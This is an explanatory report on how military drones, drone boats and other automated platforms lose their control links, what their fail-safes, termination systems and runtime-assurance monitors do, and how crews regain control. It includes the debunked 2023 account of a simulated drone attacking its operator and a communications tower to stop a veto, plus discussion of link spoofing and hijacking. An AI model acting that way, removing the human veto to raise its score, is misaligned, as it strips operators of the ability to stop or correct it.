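# Regaining control of automated military systems and establishing what they did

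## What loss of control means and what has to be recovered

Armed forces operate aircraft, boats and ground robots that carry an automated system in place of a crew. Such a vehicle or weapon is called a platform. People direct it over a control link, the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries commands to the platform and reports back. Loss of control means that these people can no longer make the platform do what they intend, or stop what it is doing. Somebody then has to regain control of the platform or stop it, and work out what it did, usually from incomplete evidence. The US military faced both tasks in 1956, with a propeller aircraft that had no real computer on board.

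### The Battle of Palmdale

On the morning of 16 August 1956, the US Navy launched a pilotless F6F-5K Hellcat, a Second World War fighter converted to radio control, from Point Mugu on the Californian coast. It was to be a target for missile tests over the Pacific. Ground radios were to guide it until it was airborne, when a "mother plane" would take over, according to a local history in Cougar News. The controllers soon found that the aircraft did not respond to their commands. It climbed, turned southeast and headed for Los Angeles.

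The Navy called for help, and two Air Force F-89D Scorpion jets took off to shoot the Hellcat down. The X-Hunters, the team that later found the wreck, give the fullest account of what followed in *The Battle of Palmdale*. The jets caught up with the drone at 30,000 feet and followed it, waiting for it to reach open country. Each carried 104 unguided rockets and no cannon. Because the drone was turning almost continuously, the crews chose the automatic firing mode meant for attacks in a turn, but the rockets would not fire because of a design fault that was discovered later. The crews switched to manual firing, but their gun sights had been removed a month earlier because an automatic system seemed to make them unnecessary. According to Cougar News' *Santa Clarita Valley History In Pictures*, engineers had also built the radar firing system to hit jet bombers flying at around the speed of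 sound, while the Hellcat was flying at perhaps 180 miles per hour. The crews fired all 208 rockets, and every one missed.

The rockets came down on northern Los Angeles County. According to the X-Hunters, the three main brush fires burned about 600 acres, though Cougar News gives a smaller area for one of them. It took 500 firefighters two days to bring the fires under control, and one fire came within 100 yards of an explosives plant. Fragments went through houses in Palmdale and destroyed a parked truck whose two occupants had just left it to eat lunch, but nobody was hurt. The Hellcat ran out of fuel, cut three power lines and broke up in empty desert eight miles east of Palmdale Airport. Five days later, 175 rockets were still missing, and Air Force officials warned that they were armed.

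Nearly all the damage came from the attempt to stop the drone. Only hindsight suggests that the Navy should have let it fly on, because it had already crossed Los Angeles once and could have stalled or run out of fuel over the city. The crews always knew where the drone was, but not where it would go next. When it seemed to be heading for thinly populated country, it turned back toward Los Angeles, which pushed the crews into firing by hand.

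### Five conditions

Aviation regulators have the most exact vocabulary for losing a radio link. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), a set of standards from the United Nations' civil aviation agency that becomes applicable on 26 November 2026, distinguishes an interruption from a loss. An interruption is any temporary period in which the link is unavailable, discontinuous or too slow, or its data is not trustworthy enough. The link counts as lost only when the interruption outlasts a "decision time", the longest the pilot may go without managing the flight, given the airspace and the conditions. A link can therefore be lost while some data still gets through.

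The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2023) of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides the link into an uplink for commands and a downlink for the aircraft's status. The FAA's *N JO 7110.724 5-2-9 UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers, classifies the failure of either as a lost link. After an ordinary lost link, the aircraft carries out a preplanned manoeuvre. The FAA uses a separate word, "flyaway", for an aircraft that the pilot cannot control and that is not behaving in a predictable or planned way, as was the case with the Hellcat.

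These are terms for managing air traffic, and they leave out several situations that matter to a military operator. Sorting situations by what the operator still knows and can still do is more useful, and gives five conditions.

**Lost link.** The operator has only the last report the platform sent and knowledge of its pre-set response, which might be to circle or fly home. The operator has to extrapolate everything else, and those estimates soon become unreliable. A drone flying at 40 metres per second can be 12 kilometres from its last reported position after five minutes. The operator can try to restore the link from another station or on another frequency, and can warn people in the drone's path. If only the uplink has failed, the operator still receives reports but cannot steer the drone. Commands may still reach it if only the downlink has failed, though the operator no longer receives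 its reports.

Enemies cause this on purpose by jamming, which drowns the link in radio noise. Matthew Corbett, an army officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that all but a few drones depend on a human operator for flight control, navigation, the camera and the final approach to a target, so a broken link removes all of these at once. Both armies in Ukraine have heavily jammed each other's drones, and one response has been to run the link through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the aircraft. Palmdale was probably a lost link too. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* gives two possible causes, a failed transmitter on the ground or a broken receiver in the aircraft, either of which would have cut the uplink.

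**Rejected commands.** The link works, so reports arrive and commands go out, but the platform does not carry out the commands. Its software may be in a mode that locks out manual steering, or may treat the commands as invalid because a cryptographic key has expired. The operator still has a good deal of information, and each failed command adds to it. If a drone accepts a command to move its camera but rejects one to turn, the radio is working and the fault is elsewhere in the drone. The operator can try other commands, another control station, or a separate emergency channel if the designers provided one.

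**A mistaken command** can cause a loss of control even when nothing on board is broken. An operator enters a wrong coordinate or selects the wrong aircraft from a list, and the platform executes the order as sent. The link works and the reports are accurate, but the operator has a false belief about what is happening. The remedy is simpler than for any other kind of loss of control, because a second command can correct the mistake if someone notices it before a weapon has left the aircraft. This is still a loss of control, although the platform obeys, because it does something its operators do not intend and they cannot stop it until they notice the mistake.

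**Someone else in command.** An intruder may send orders over the link with stolen or forged credentials, or may broadcast false navigation signals, a technique called spoofing, so that the drone steers itself to the wrong place while following its proper orders. This is the hardest case in which to establish what is happening, because the drone's reports may be false. A spoofed drone reports the position it has computed, so the operator's map shows nothing wrong. The operator has to check the reports against an independent source, such as radar. The options after that include changing the keys, or shutting the link down in the hope that the drone's pre-set response takes over.

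**No link from launch.** Some platforms fly with no connection at all. The operator knows the mission that the crew loaded, the time of launch, and how the system behaved in tests. After launch, the operator can intervene only by physically intercepting the platform. Corbett notes that the autonomous systems now in service follow a rigid mission plan and cannot change their tasks without a person's input. That makes them fairly predictable as long as the battlefield matches the plan, but if it stops matching, the system cannot report this to the base. People therefore have to exercise control before launch, by choosing the area, target and time limit.

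A platform can pass from one condition to another in a single flight. Corbett describes a fictional mission in which jamming cuts off a group of reconnaissance drones. They fall back on stored tasks, search a list of areas in order, and then fly back toward the place where the link broke until contact returns. The conditions can also be hard to tell apart from the control room. An operator who sends a command and sees no effect may be facing a jammer, a dead receiver, a locked flight mode or a hijacking. The sensible next step differs in each case. For example, shutting down the link is reasonable if the platform has been hijacked, but counterproductive if its flight mode is locked.

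The US military's list of causes covers all of this. It comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes. The list includes human error, software coding errors, jamming, spoofing, cyber attack, infiltration of the supply chain and unanticipated situations. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the 2023 edition repeats the list. The Pentagon is concerned with what it calls an "unintended engagement", the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to attack. Any of the five conditions can lead to one if the platform carries a weapon.

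### State

Predicting what a platform will do, or explaining what it did, requires knowing its state, which is everything inside it that, together with its future inputs, determines what it will do next. Engineers write this as *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)), where *x* is the state, *u* is the input (such as a command, a gust of wind or a camera image), and *f* is the rule, fixed by the hardware and software, that gives the next state. An outsider has only a partial view of *x*, such as a dot on a radar screen.

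A made-up example, a small armed drone with an AI model that recognises vehicles, shows how much the word covers.

| Part of the state | Example | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 120 m above a road | Where to look for it |
| Speed and heading | 15 m/s, due east | Where it will be in a minute (900 m further on) |
| Flight mode | Following a stored route | Whether a steering command has any effect |
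| Stored mission | Third of five waypoints; turn for home at 25% battery | Whether it turns round with no command |
| Weapon status | Armed, not released | How close anyone can safely go |
| Software version | Installed last week | How it handles any given input |
| AI model's memory | Ten seconds of tracking one truck | Which object it is following |
| AI model's weights (learned numerical settings) | Trained mostly on summer images | What it classifies as a truck in snow |

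Suppose the battery is at 26%. Someone watching on radar has only the first two rows and will predict that the drone will continue east. Within a minute or so it turns round. The radar was accurate, but the turn depended on the battery level and a number in the stored mission. Both are part of the state, and radar cannot show either of them.

The parts of the state also differ in how long they last. In most designs the software and weights do not change during a flight, so an identical copy may exist at base. The model's memory changes with every camera frame, and it can be lost in the crash if it is stored in a chip that needs power to hold its contents.

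### Doing what, did what, and why

Every case raises three questions that people often conflate: what the platform is doing now, what it did, and why it did it.

At Palmdale the fighter crews could see what the drone was doing by looking out of the window. What it did is also well established, since its take-off time, its route from town to town and its crash site are known. Why it did so has never been established. The published accounts give two possible causes, a fault in the transmitter on the beach or in the receiver on the aircraft, and do not decide between them. Wreck hunters who reached the site in 1997 found metal plates with serial numbers, a piece of rudder trim and fragments of the camera pods, which are enough to identify the aircraft but not to show whether its radio receiver failed.

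The questions call for different evidence. People trying to regain control need an answer to the first one quickly, and that answer is out of date minutes later. Investigators can often establish what a platform did from witnesses, radar tracks and damage on the ground, without access to its internals. The cause is harder to establish because it usually depends on the platform's internal state at one moment and the inputs it was receiving then. An owner with fifty more identical drones needs to know the cause most, because without it nobody can tell whether they share the fault. Even complete footage of an attack may not show whether a person or a program picked the target, which is the issue in the 2026 Zaporizhzhia strike.

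### Remote control, supervised automation and autonomous weapons

Under remote control a person steers. The small first-person-view drones common in Ukraine work like this: the operator watches the picture from the drone's camera and flies it into the target. Under supervised automation the machine does the steering, for instance by following a route, while a person watches and can step in. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, which is close to the Pentagon's wording. (Its 2023 edition dropped the word "human" before "operator", and Human Rights Watch points out that this changes little, because the same text defines an operator as a person.)

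These labels fit individual functions better than whole vehicles. A drone may navigate by itself while a person aims its weapon. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous functions even in armed platforms that people operate remotely or from on board.

Whether a weapon is autonomous is also a separate matter from whether it has a working link to a controller. If a drone loses its link while flying to coordinates its crew chose, the crew cannot control it, but the drone has not selected a target. An autonomous weapon may still have a working link through which a person could call it off. Supervision does depend on the link, however. If the link fails, the machine is unsupervised, and what happens next depends on how much its designers let it do alone. A writer on the U.S. Naval Institute's *Flightdeck Friday* blog describes the Hellcat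 as "operating autonomously, just not by design". The joke relies on two meanings of "autonomously", acting without a controller and deciding, and only the first applies to the Hellcat, which had no ability to choose anything.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

The best-known story of a military AI escaping control is about an event that, as far as anyone has shown, never happened. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. According to the society's summary, recounted in C4ISRNET's *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), he described a simulation in which a drone was tasked with destroying anti-aircraft missile sites and a human gave the final yes or no. The drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator,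 whose "no" prevented that. When the trainers took points away for attacking the operator, it attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton had "mis-spoke" and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment", but added that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports no evidence for the events in the original account, though the fact-checkers could not verify every simulation the Air Force may have run or find out who had devised the thought experiment.

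If a system earns points only for destroying targets, and a person can block the attack, then anything that removes the person's ability to block it raises the score. A sufficiently capable system might find a way to do this, and penalizing one method would not rule out others. That is a fair reason to test for the behaviour before fielding a weapon trained this way. But Hamilton's view that the behaviour is plausible is one officer's judgement, and the story is not based on any real or simulated drone.

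## What the machine does by itself when contact is lost

A platform that loses its control link carries out instructions its designers and crew stored on board before launch. These instructions vary. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012), a student project sponsored by the research organisation MITRE, noted that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made the aircraft harder for air traffic controllers to predict. The order of events is usually the same, though: messages stop arriving, a timer runs out, the software declares the link lost, and a stored response begins.

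### From a missed message to a lost link

A ground station typically keeps sending either a stream of short messages or a continuous tone, even when the operator is not steering. The receiver on board checks this signal and starts a timer as soon as it is missing or corrupted. If the signal returns before the timer runs out, the timer resets and the flight continues. Otherwise the aircraft treats the link as lost. Some aircraft then switch their transponder, the radio that answers air traffic control radar, to 7400, the code for a lost link.

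Designers have to choose what counts as the signal coming back. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share for equipment that ends a flight, recommends that a single valid command reset the timer in one class of receiver, and that the signal stay up for at least 10 milliseconds in the others. Either test is enough for a device that only has to pick up an order to terminate, but a steering link needs a stricter one. If jamming let one message through every 50 seconds, a 60-second timer that resets on a single message would never run out, although nobody could fly an aircraft over such a link.

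### What each response needs in order to work

The mildest response is to keep following the flight plan. Controllers already have the plan, and the link may return along the way. The aircraft needs working navigation, enough fuel, and a plan that stays sensible with nobody watching for weather or other traffic.

The aircraft can also hold, or circle at a fixed point, while the crew try to restore the link. Holding burns fuel, so the software has to stop early enough to fly home, and it doesn't help if the holding point is inside the area an enemy is jamming. An aircraft can stay up for hours with nobody in control. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Report loss of control caused Predator crash*, one crew lost its link about eight and a half hours into a mission, after a hardware failure and an incorrect restart of the control stations, and never regained it. The drone crashed about 21 hours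 into the flight.

Climbing helps when a hill or the horizon has blocked the signal. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the aircraft's height in metres. A drone at 100 metres can therefore reach a ground antenna about 41 kilometres away, and one at 1,000 metres can reach about 130 kilometres. But climbing also exposes the drone to more jammers and may take it into other aircraft's airspace.

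An automatic climb also requires enough speed. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, describes an unmanned aeroplane that lost its radio link while flying low and slowly on approach to an ice runway. About a second later it switched to "Home" mode, which someone had mistakenly left selected after a test earlier in the flight. The autopilot commanded a climb toward a point above the runway, and the aircraft stalled. The link returned too late to recover. The stored response caused the crash, as the brief dropout was probably harmless in itself.

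To return to base, a drone needs to know its position and have a clear route and enough fuel. If jamming blocks the satellite signals it uses to find its position, it can fall back on inertial sensors, which track its movement by measuring acceleration. But small errors in those measurements cause position errors that grow with the square of time. For example, a constant error of one thousandth of the acceleration of gravity puts the estimated position out by 18 metres after one minute and by nearly 1.8 kilometres after ten. In the Modern War Institute article, Matthew Corbett proposes combining inertial sensors with a map that the drone builds of its surroundings. He says that the necessary techniques exist but that no single military drone has all of them.

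Spoofing is worse than jamming here. If false satellite signals shift the drone's computed position five kilometres north of its true position, a drone returning to base will fly to a spot five kilometres south of it and may try to land there.

Landing also requires an accurate height reading. FlightGlobal reported that an early Fire Scout, a robot helicopter for the US Navy, crashed 26 minutes into a test flight. Investigators traced the crash to damaged antennas on its radar altimeter, which falsely indicated that the helicopter was just above the ground.

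All these responses except an unpowered landing are designed for an aircraft with a working engine. In 2006 a US Customs and Border Protection drone lost engine power and flew its lost-link route while descending. The NTSB found that its electrical system, running on the battery, had shut off equipment, including the transponder, to save power. Air traffic controllers therefore lost the transponder signal as the aircraft was descending out of the airspace set aside for it.

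### Boats that stop

Unlike an aeroplane in flight, a boat or a ground robot can stop. In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch about 30 drone boats running Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal, as retold in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reported that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely, but in a routine follow-up report Navy personnel wrote that company representatives had misguided the military.

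In the previous section's terms, these boats were rejecting commands rather than responding to a lost link. The published account does not explain why. Idling kept them from running off, as a fail-safe should, but a stationary boat is safe only if everything around it can avoid it. In a separate Navy test off California that July, according to Reuters, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat ran into its side and vaulted over its deck. The two boats came from different manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. A fleet therefore needs a rule for the boats still moving as well as for the one that has stopped.

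### How long to wait

A longer time limit means fewer healthy aircraft are destroyed because of brief dropouts, but it lets a runaway aircraft travel further. Suppose, for illustration, that the link drops out once every 10 flight hours, that dropout durations are exponentially distributed with an average of 20 seconds, and that the aircraft ends its own flight once the link has been down for *T* seconds. The share of dropouts that outlast the limit is then e^(−*T*/20). With a 60-second limit this is e^(−3), or about 5%, so about one dropout in 20 destroys a healthy aircraft, which is one false termination every 200 flight hours.

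| Limit | Distance flown at 100 m/s before it acts | Hours per false termination | The same, if 1% of dropouts last ten minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 s | 6 km | about 200 | about 170 |
| 120 s | 12 km | about 4,000 | about 800 |
| 180 s | 18 km | about 81,000 | about 990 |

If dropout lengths follow an exponential curve, tripling the limit makes false terminations 400 times rarer but lets the machine travel 12 kilometres further before termination. Hills, jammers and broken transmitters cause interruptions much longer than a momentary fade. The last column includes a few of these, and with them tripling the limit makes false terminations only about six times rarer. A designer who has measured dropouts only in peacetime over flat ground will probably base the limit on the exponential curve and so underestimate how often long dropouts occur.

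The calculation also shows why many systems should have two time limits. A turn for home is easy to reverse, so it can begin after a short wait, but an irreversible response needs a longer one.

Air traffic controllers need time too. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment for the FAA that tried to measure how much. Ten controllers managed simulated traffic cruising between airports, each working alone through 14 half-hour scenarios. In 13 of them, an unmanned aircraft lost its link. The researchers varied the wait between the 7400 code and the controller receiving the aircraft's new route (one or four minutes), and then the wait before the aircraft first turned (two or four minutes). The route arrived by radio from the aircraft's pilot, on a sheet of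 paper, or on the screen, where the controller could accept it with a few clicks.

On average, controllers finished entering a route 63 seconds after receiving it on screen, 110 seconds after receiving it on paper, and 228 seconds after receiving it by voice. When the aircraft turned after only two minutes, it had often begun its turn before the controller had entered the route. Aircraft came too close to each other only three times in the experiment, and none of those incidents involved the lost-link aircraft. Thompson and colleagues recommended that controllers get the route within two minutes and that the aircraft then fly straight for at least four more. These times may be optimistic, because the controllers knew before each scenario which delays to expect if a link failed.

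The faster of the two simulated drone types cruised at 330 knots, or about 10 kilometres a minute. If the route took the full two minutes to arrive, the aircraft would fly some 60 kilometres before turning. That distance is acceptable in managed airspace but far too long on a test range with a town beyond its edge, so no single limit can suit both.

A companion experiment tested lost-link routes, rather than waiting times, in the busier airspace around airports. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019), five pairs of controllers handled aircraft that lost their links during departure, arrival or cruise. The aircraft followed standard lost-link routes built into the same kind of published procedures that crewed aircraft use, and the controllers rated this as effective.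 Earlier FAA work had found that controllers cared more about knowing which procedure an aircraft would follow than about what the procedure was, so the 2019 report recommends that each airport use consistent procedures.

### Flight termination

The final response is to end the flight deliberately. Test ranges install a separate system for this that works even when the rest of the aircraft does not. On a rocket, this system usually uses explosives. For an aeroplane, the Range Commanders Council notes that it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft can no longer glide and falls within an area cleared in advance. The system has its own power supply. Its receiver accepts an order to terminate only after a separate order to arm, and nobody can revoke termination once it begins.

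The standard requires crewed aircraft converted into targets to carry at least one termination path that is independent of the normal controls. The Hellcat of 1956 was a converted aircraft of this kind, and such a device could have brought it down soon after take-off, before it reached Los Angeles and before anyone fired rockets at it.

A termination system must have a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Testing alone could hardly show this, because it would take thousands of full trials and each one wrecks the vehicle. If the true reliability were exactly 0.999, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999^*n*. To be 95% confident that the system is better than that, testers need enough successes in a row to bring this chance down to 5%. That takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) trials, which rounds up to 2,995, all without a failure. A single failure would raise the number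 above 4,700.

The standard treats the requirement as met if the builder follows its design rules, tests the components thoroughly, and checks the whole system before flight. The 0.999 figure is therefore a prediction about a well-built system, not an observed success rate. Much of the prediction depends on duplication. If two receivers each work 97% of the time and fail independently, at least one will work 99.91% of the time. The standard's measures for keeping failures independent are meant to prevent one impact or vibration from disabling both duplicates. They include separate batteries and cables, and mounting the duplicates far apart and at different angles.

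Its rules on unintended termination are looser. No single fault may stop the system from working, but a single fault may set it off if the owner formally accepts the risk to the mission and an analysis shows that people on the ground are safe. This ordering is reasonable for a test range, where a lost aircraft costs money but a runaway may kill someone. Federal rules for space launches, which CustomsMobile reproduces, are stricter about the transmitting side and allow no single fault in the command system to send an unintended termination message.

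### Two aircraft destroyed by their own safety systems

Lockheed Martin's only P-175 Polecat, a tailless high-altitude drone with a wingspan of about 27 metres, was flying over the Nevada test range on 18 December 2006 when its termination system activated and brought it down. Lockheed told FlightGlobal that the drone had been "functioning normally, performing well and in full positive control by the ground operators". The company blamed a failure in the range's ground equipment for flight termination, which triggered the automatic fail-safe on board. As designed, the fail-safe ended the flight irreversibly before the aircraft could leave the range.

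This account comes from an interested party, since it blames the range's equipment and not Lockheed's aircraft. It also leaves open whether the ground equipment stopped transmitting or sent a wrong signal. It seems more likely that it stopped transmitting, because such a fail-safe usually triggers when the receiver loses an expected signal. If so, duplicate receivers would not have helped. The Range Commanders Council's standard allows designers to connect two receivers so that neither can terminate the flight until both have detected a fault, but both would have lost the same transmitter's signal at the same moment.

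The standard mentions another arrangement, in which the fail-safe acts only if the termination signal and the ordinary control link are both lost. This might have saved the Polecat, whose operators still had full control, according to Lockheed. The drawback is that an undetected failure of the control link can keep the fail-safe from acting when it should, and the standard warns designers to look for this.

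A Global Hawk, a large US reconnaissance drone then still in development, crashed after apparently obeying a genuine termination order meant for another Global Hawk. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reports that it shut down its engine, erased its classified data, rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dived into the California desert. Investigators found that another Air Force team more than 100 miles away had been trying out the termination command at the time to prepare for a different test. The remedy is to give each aircraft its own code, since no choice of time limit protects against an order meant for another aircraft.

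### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance tries to keep the aircraft flying within safe limits instead of sacrificing it, as termination does, and it works without a communications link. A complex controller, perhaps an AI model that nobody can fully verify, flies the aircraft most of the time. A monitor repeatedly compares the aircraft's state with a safety limit. If the aircraft gets so close to the limit that a safe escape will soon be impossible, the monitor switches control to a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly. This backup may only bank the aircraft 30 degrees and turn away.

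The hard part is working out how close to the edge of its permitted area an aircraft can get before the monitor must act. Take an aircraft flying straight toward the edge at 100 metres per second. The radius of its turn is *v*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. At a bank angle of 30 degrees, the radius is about 1.77 kilometres. One second for the monitor to react adds 100 metres, and an uncertain position might add 50. A tailwind of 20 metres per second would push the aircraft roughly another 550 metres during the 28 seconds of the turn. The monitor therefore has to act about 2.5 kilometres before the edge. If it waits until 1.9 kilometres, the backup will work in still air, but that tailwind would carry the aircraft over the edge. Any proof that the aircraft stays inside holds only for the speeds, winds and sensor errors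 that the engineers assumed.

The monitor also needs an accurate position. The UK accident report *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) describes a test flight in which a navigation module developed a fault. Shortly after launch, the ground station lost command and control, and the drone flew out of its geofence, the stored boundary meant to contain it. The operator could not restore accurate navigation and, after confirming that the drone had not strayed over a populated area, terminated the flight. The drone fell vertically. The company has since added software that switches to other sources of position and a clear warning on the pilot's screen. A boundary check gives no protection if it relies on the same faulty module as the autopilot, so the monitor should have its own source of position wherever weight and cost allow.

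### Limits for a platform launched without a link

A platform that never had a link has no time-out to trigger anything. Unless someone shoots it down, only the limits its crew set before launch can end the mission, and these limits fail in different ways.

Fuel is the hardest limit to defeat, but it still lets a drone travel far. A drone that carries an hour's fuel and flies at 100 metres per second can go 360 kilometres in any direction. Running out of fuel brings it down but does not disarm a warhead. A timer can set a tighter limit. If the crew set it to end the flight after ten minutes, the same drone can reach at most 60 kilometres, and the area in which it might come down is 36 times smaller. A jammer cannot interfere with the timer, because it needs no outside signal. The timer can also disarm the weapon, as the law requires of some mines. However, it ends the flight regardless of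 what is below.

A limit on area is more useful to a commander because it can follow the edge of a town. But it is only as accurate as the drone's navigation, and false satellite signals shift the boundary along with the drone's computed position. A drift of 1.8 kilometres, as in the inertial example above, could put a village inside a zone that the crew drew to exclude it.

The limit on target type is the weakest because it depends on software identifying objects correctly. In Corbett's proposed design, software labels the objects in the camera picture and compares each label with a list of wanted targets. The drone in his example only reports a match to its operator, so a person can still catch a mistake. If the same check were used to release a weapon, a tractor mislabelled as an armoured vehicle would pass it. Engineers can measure the error rate on existing pictures, but it may be quite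 different in new weather or against an enemy who uses decoys. Tighter limits on area and time would reduce the number of tractors the drone could encounter.

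## How operators take back control

While a platform carries out its stored response, its crew try to regain control, following much the same steps for an aircraft, a boat or a ground robot. They notice the fault, confirm that the displayed status is current, try another link or control station, authenticate, command a simple mode, check that the platform obeys, and then restore its functions one at a time. Skipping a step can turn a minor fault into a crash, as happened in Arizona in April 2006.

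### A frozen console

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains how the engine stopped on the US Customs and Border Protection drone that then dropped off air traffic controllers' screens. The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the pilot's console, a lever opened the engine's fuel valve in its forward position and closed it in its middle position. The same lever on the other console adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. If control of the aircraft switched to the camera operator's console, that console's lever controlled the fuel valve, and a lever left in the middle would shut off the fuel.

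According to the pilot, his console froze, and he switched control to the camera console. He did not consult the checklist, which would have told him to match the consoles' levers first. The camera console's lever was in the middle position, so switching control cut off the fuel.

The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's main display did not show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. Another screen listed the engine fault among several other warnings in no order of urgency, and the system used the same tone for every kind of fault. The pilot could not tell whether the second console had frozen as well. It was working, and the NTSB concluded from the recorded data that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly diagnosed the failure. Instead he deliberately sent the drone onto its lost-link route. The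 drone kept sinking until it was too low for a direct radio link, and its satellite link was among the equipment that had already shut off. It crashed within 100 yards of a house but hurt no one.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of the instructor he needed beside him to fly this type of drone. But the design made the mistake easy to make. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar drone operated by the Coast Guard had stopped in the same way, though that crew restarted it. A change proposed after the 2006 crash would block any transfer while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess it because neither the agency nor the manufacturer had released the details. Such a block seems better than a checklist, since it still works when the pilot is in a hurry.

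### What can fail at each step

Crews may not notice the fault, because a frozen screen can look like an uneventful flight. The Arizona system showed no message when a console locked up, and the only clue might be that some numbers updated less often than usual. Designers can help by stamping every report with the time and showing its age on the screen. Zooming the camera quickly tests both the display and the radio, since a frozen picture will not change.

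Handing a drone from one control station to another can leave both in command. Suppose the first station's screen has frozen but its transmitter keeps repeating an order to hold 500 metres, while the second station orders a climb to 1,000. A drone that obeys the latest message will keep climbing and descending between the two heights. One remedy is to give each new station a higher number than the last and have the drone ignore orders with a lower number than the current station's. The outgoing crew should keep control until the incoming crew confirm that they have it, or a lost message could leave nobody in command.

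Authentication can lock out legitimate operators. A secure link typically attaches to each command a code calculated from the message and a secret key, so that the platform can reject forgeries. Each command may also carry a counter that has to keep rising, so that the platform can reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. If the backup station's counter is behind, the platform will reject its genuine orders as copies. The crew may then be tempted to turn the checks off, but this would let anyone with a suitable transmitter take over. It is safer to synchronise the backup station before launch.

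When the link returns, commands queued during the outage may all arrive at once. If an operator pressed "turn right 20 degrees" five times because nothing seemed to happen, the drone may now turn 100 degrees. Commands should therefore specify a heading, such as "fly due east", so that repeating them doesn't change the result. Every command should also expire after a set time. This matters most for an order to attack, since the target may have left during the outage and civilians may have arrived.

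The first order after contact returns should be minimal, such as circling for an aircraft or idling for a boat. To check that the platform obeys, the crew have to see the order's effect, ideally on radar or another sensor off the platform, because an acknowledgement may show only that the receiver got the message. The order should also be for something the platform would not have done anyway. If a drone's stored route is about to turn it east, a westward turn on command is strong evidence of control, but an eastward one is weak evidence.

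The crew can then restore manual steering first, followed by the stored route, target tracking and finally the weapon. If the fault reappears just after they reload the route, they know where to start looking for the cause, which they would not if they had switched everything on at once. Restarting the software to a known state is more drastic and has its own risks.

### A towed boat and a stalled boat

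Two US Navy accidents in the summer of 2025 involved drone boats that nobody intended to be moving. On the afternoon of 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in southern California. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson says the drone boat received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain out of the water, and he declined medical attention. The Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

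The collision described earlier, in which one drone boat hit another that had stalled, followed in July. Reuters reported on both accidents in August, and TRT World carries the full text. One anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied software that controlled some of the vessels. The Pentagon has not explained the pause, so the pause does not show that L3Harris's software was at fault.

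A simple rule is to hold the rest of the fleet before the crew start fixing the stalled boat. Before anyone attaches a tow line, someone should physically disconnect the boat's engine from its controls so that no command, whether from a person or a software fault, can start it.

### Why supervisors take over badly

A person who has only been watching an automatic system is less prepared to take over than the pilot in Arizona, who was already flying the aircraft when the trouble began. John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with automated air defences, much of it as a psychologist for the US Army. He writes that people are bad at staying alert while nothing happens, so they are slow to detect a fault. They have also lost track of the situation and must rebuild their picture of it before they can choose a sensible action. One general described the job to Hawley's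 laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The supervisor may also be wrong about which mode the system is in, so an order that looks correct has an unexpected effect. Manual skills also fade over months.

The best measurements of takeover time come from cars. In a 2017 experiment, Eriksson and Stanton asked drivers to take over from automation when there was no emergency. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton therefore argued that researchers should report the full distribution and not just an average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of many such studies, found that mean times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged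 2.72 seconds. A drone at 40 metres per second covers about 110 metres in 2.72 seconds but more than a kilometre in 25.7, so designers need to allow for slow responses as well as average ones.

These figures probably underestimate how long drone operators need to take over, because a driver sits in the vehicle and can look up at the road, whereas a drone operator has to work out the situation from screens. A quick takeover can also be a poor one, because a driver may grab the wheel before understanding what is ahead.

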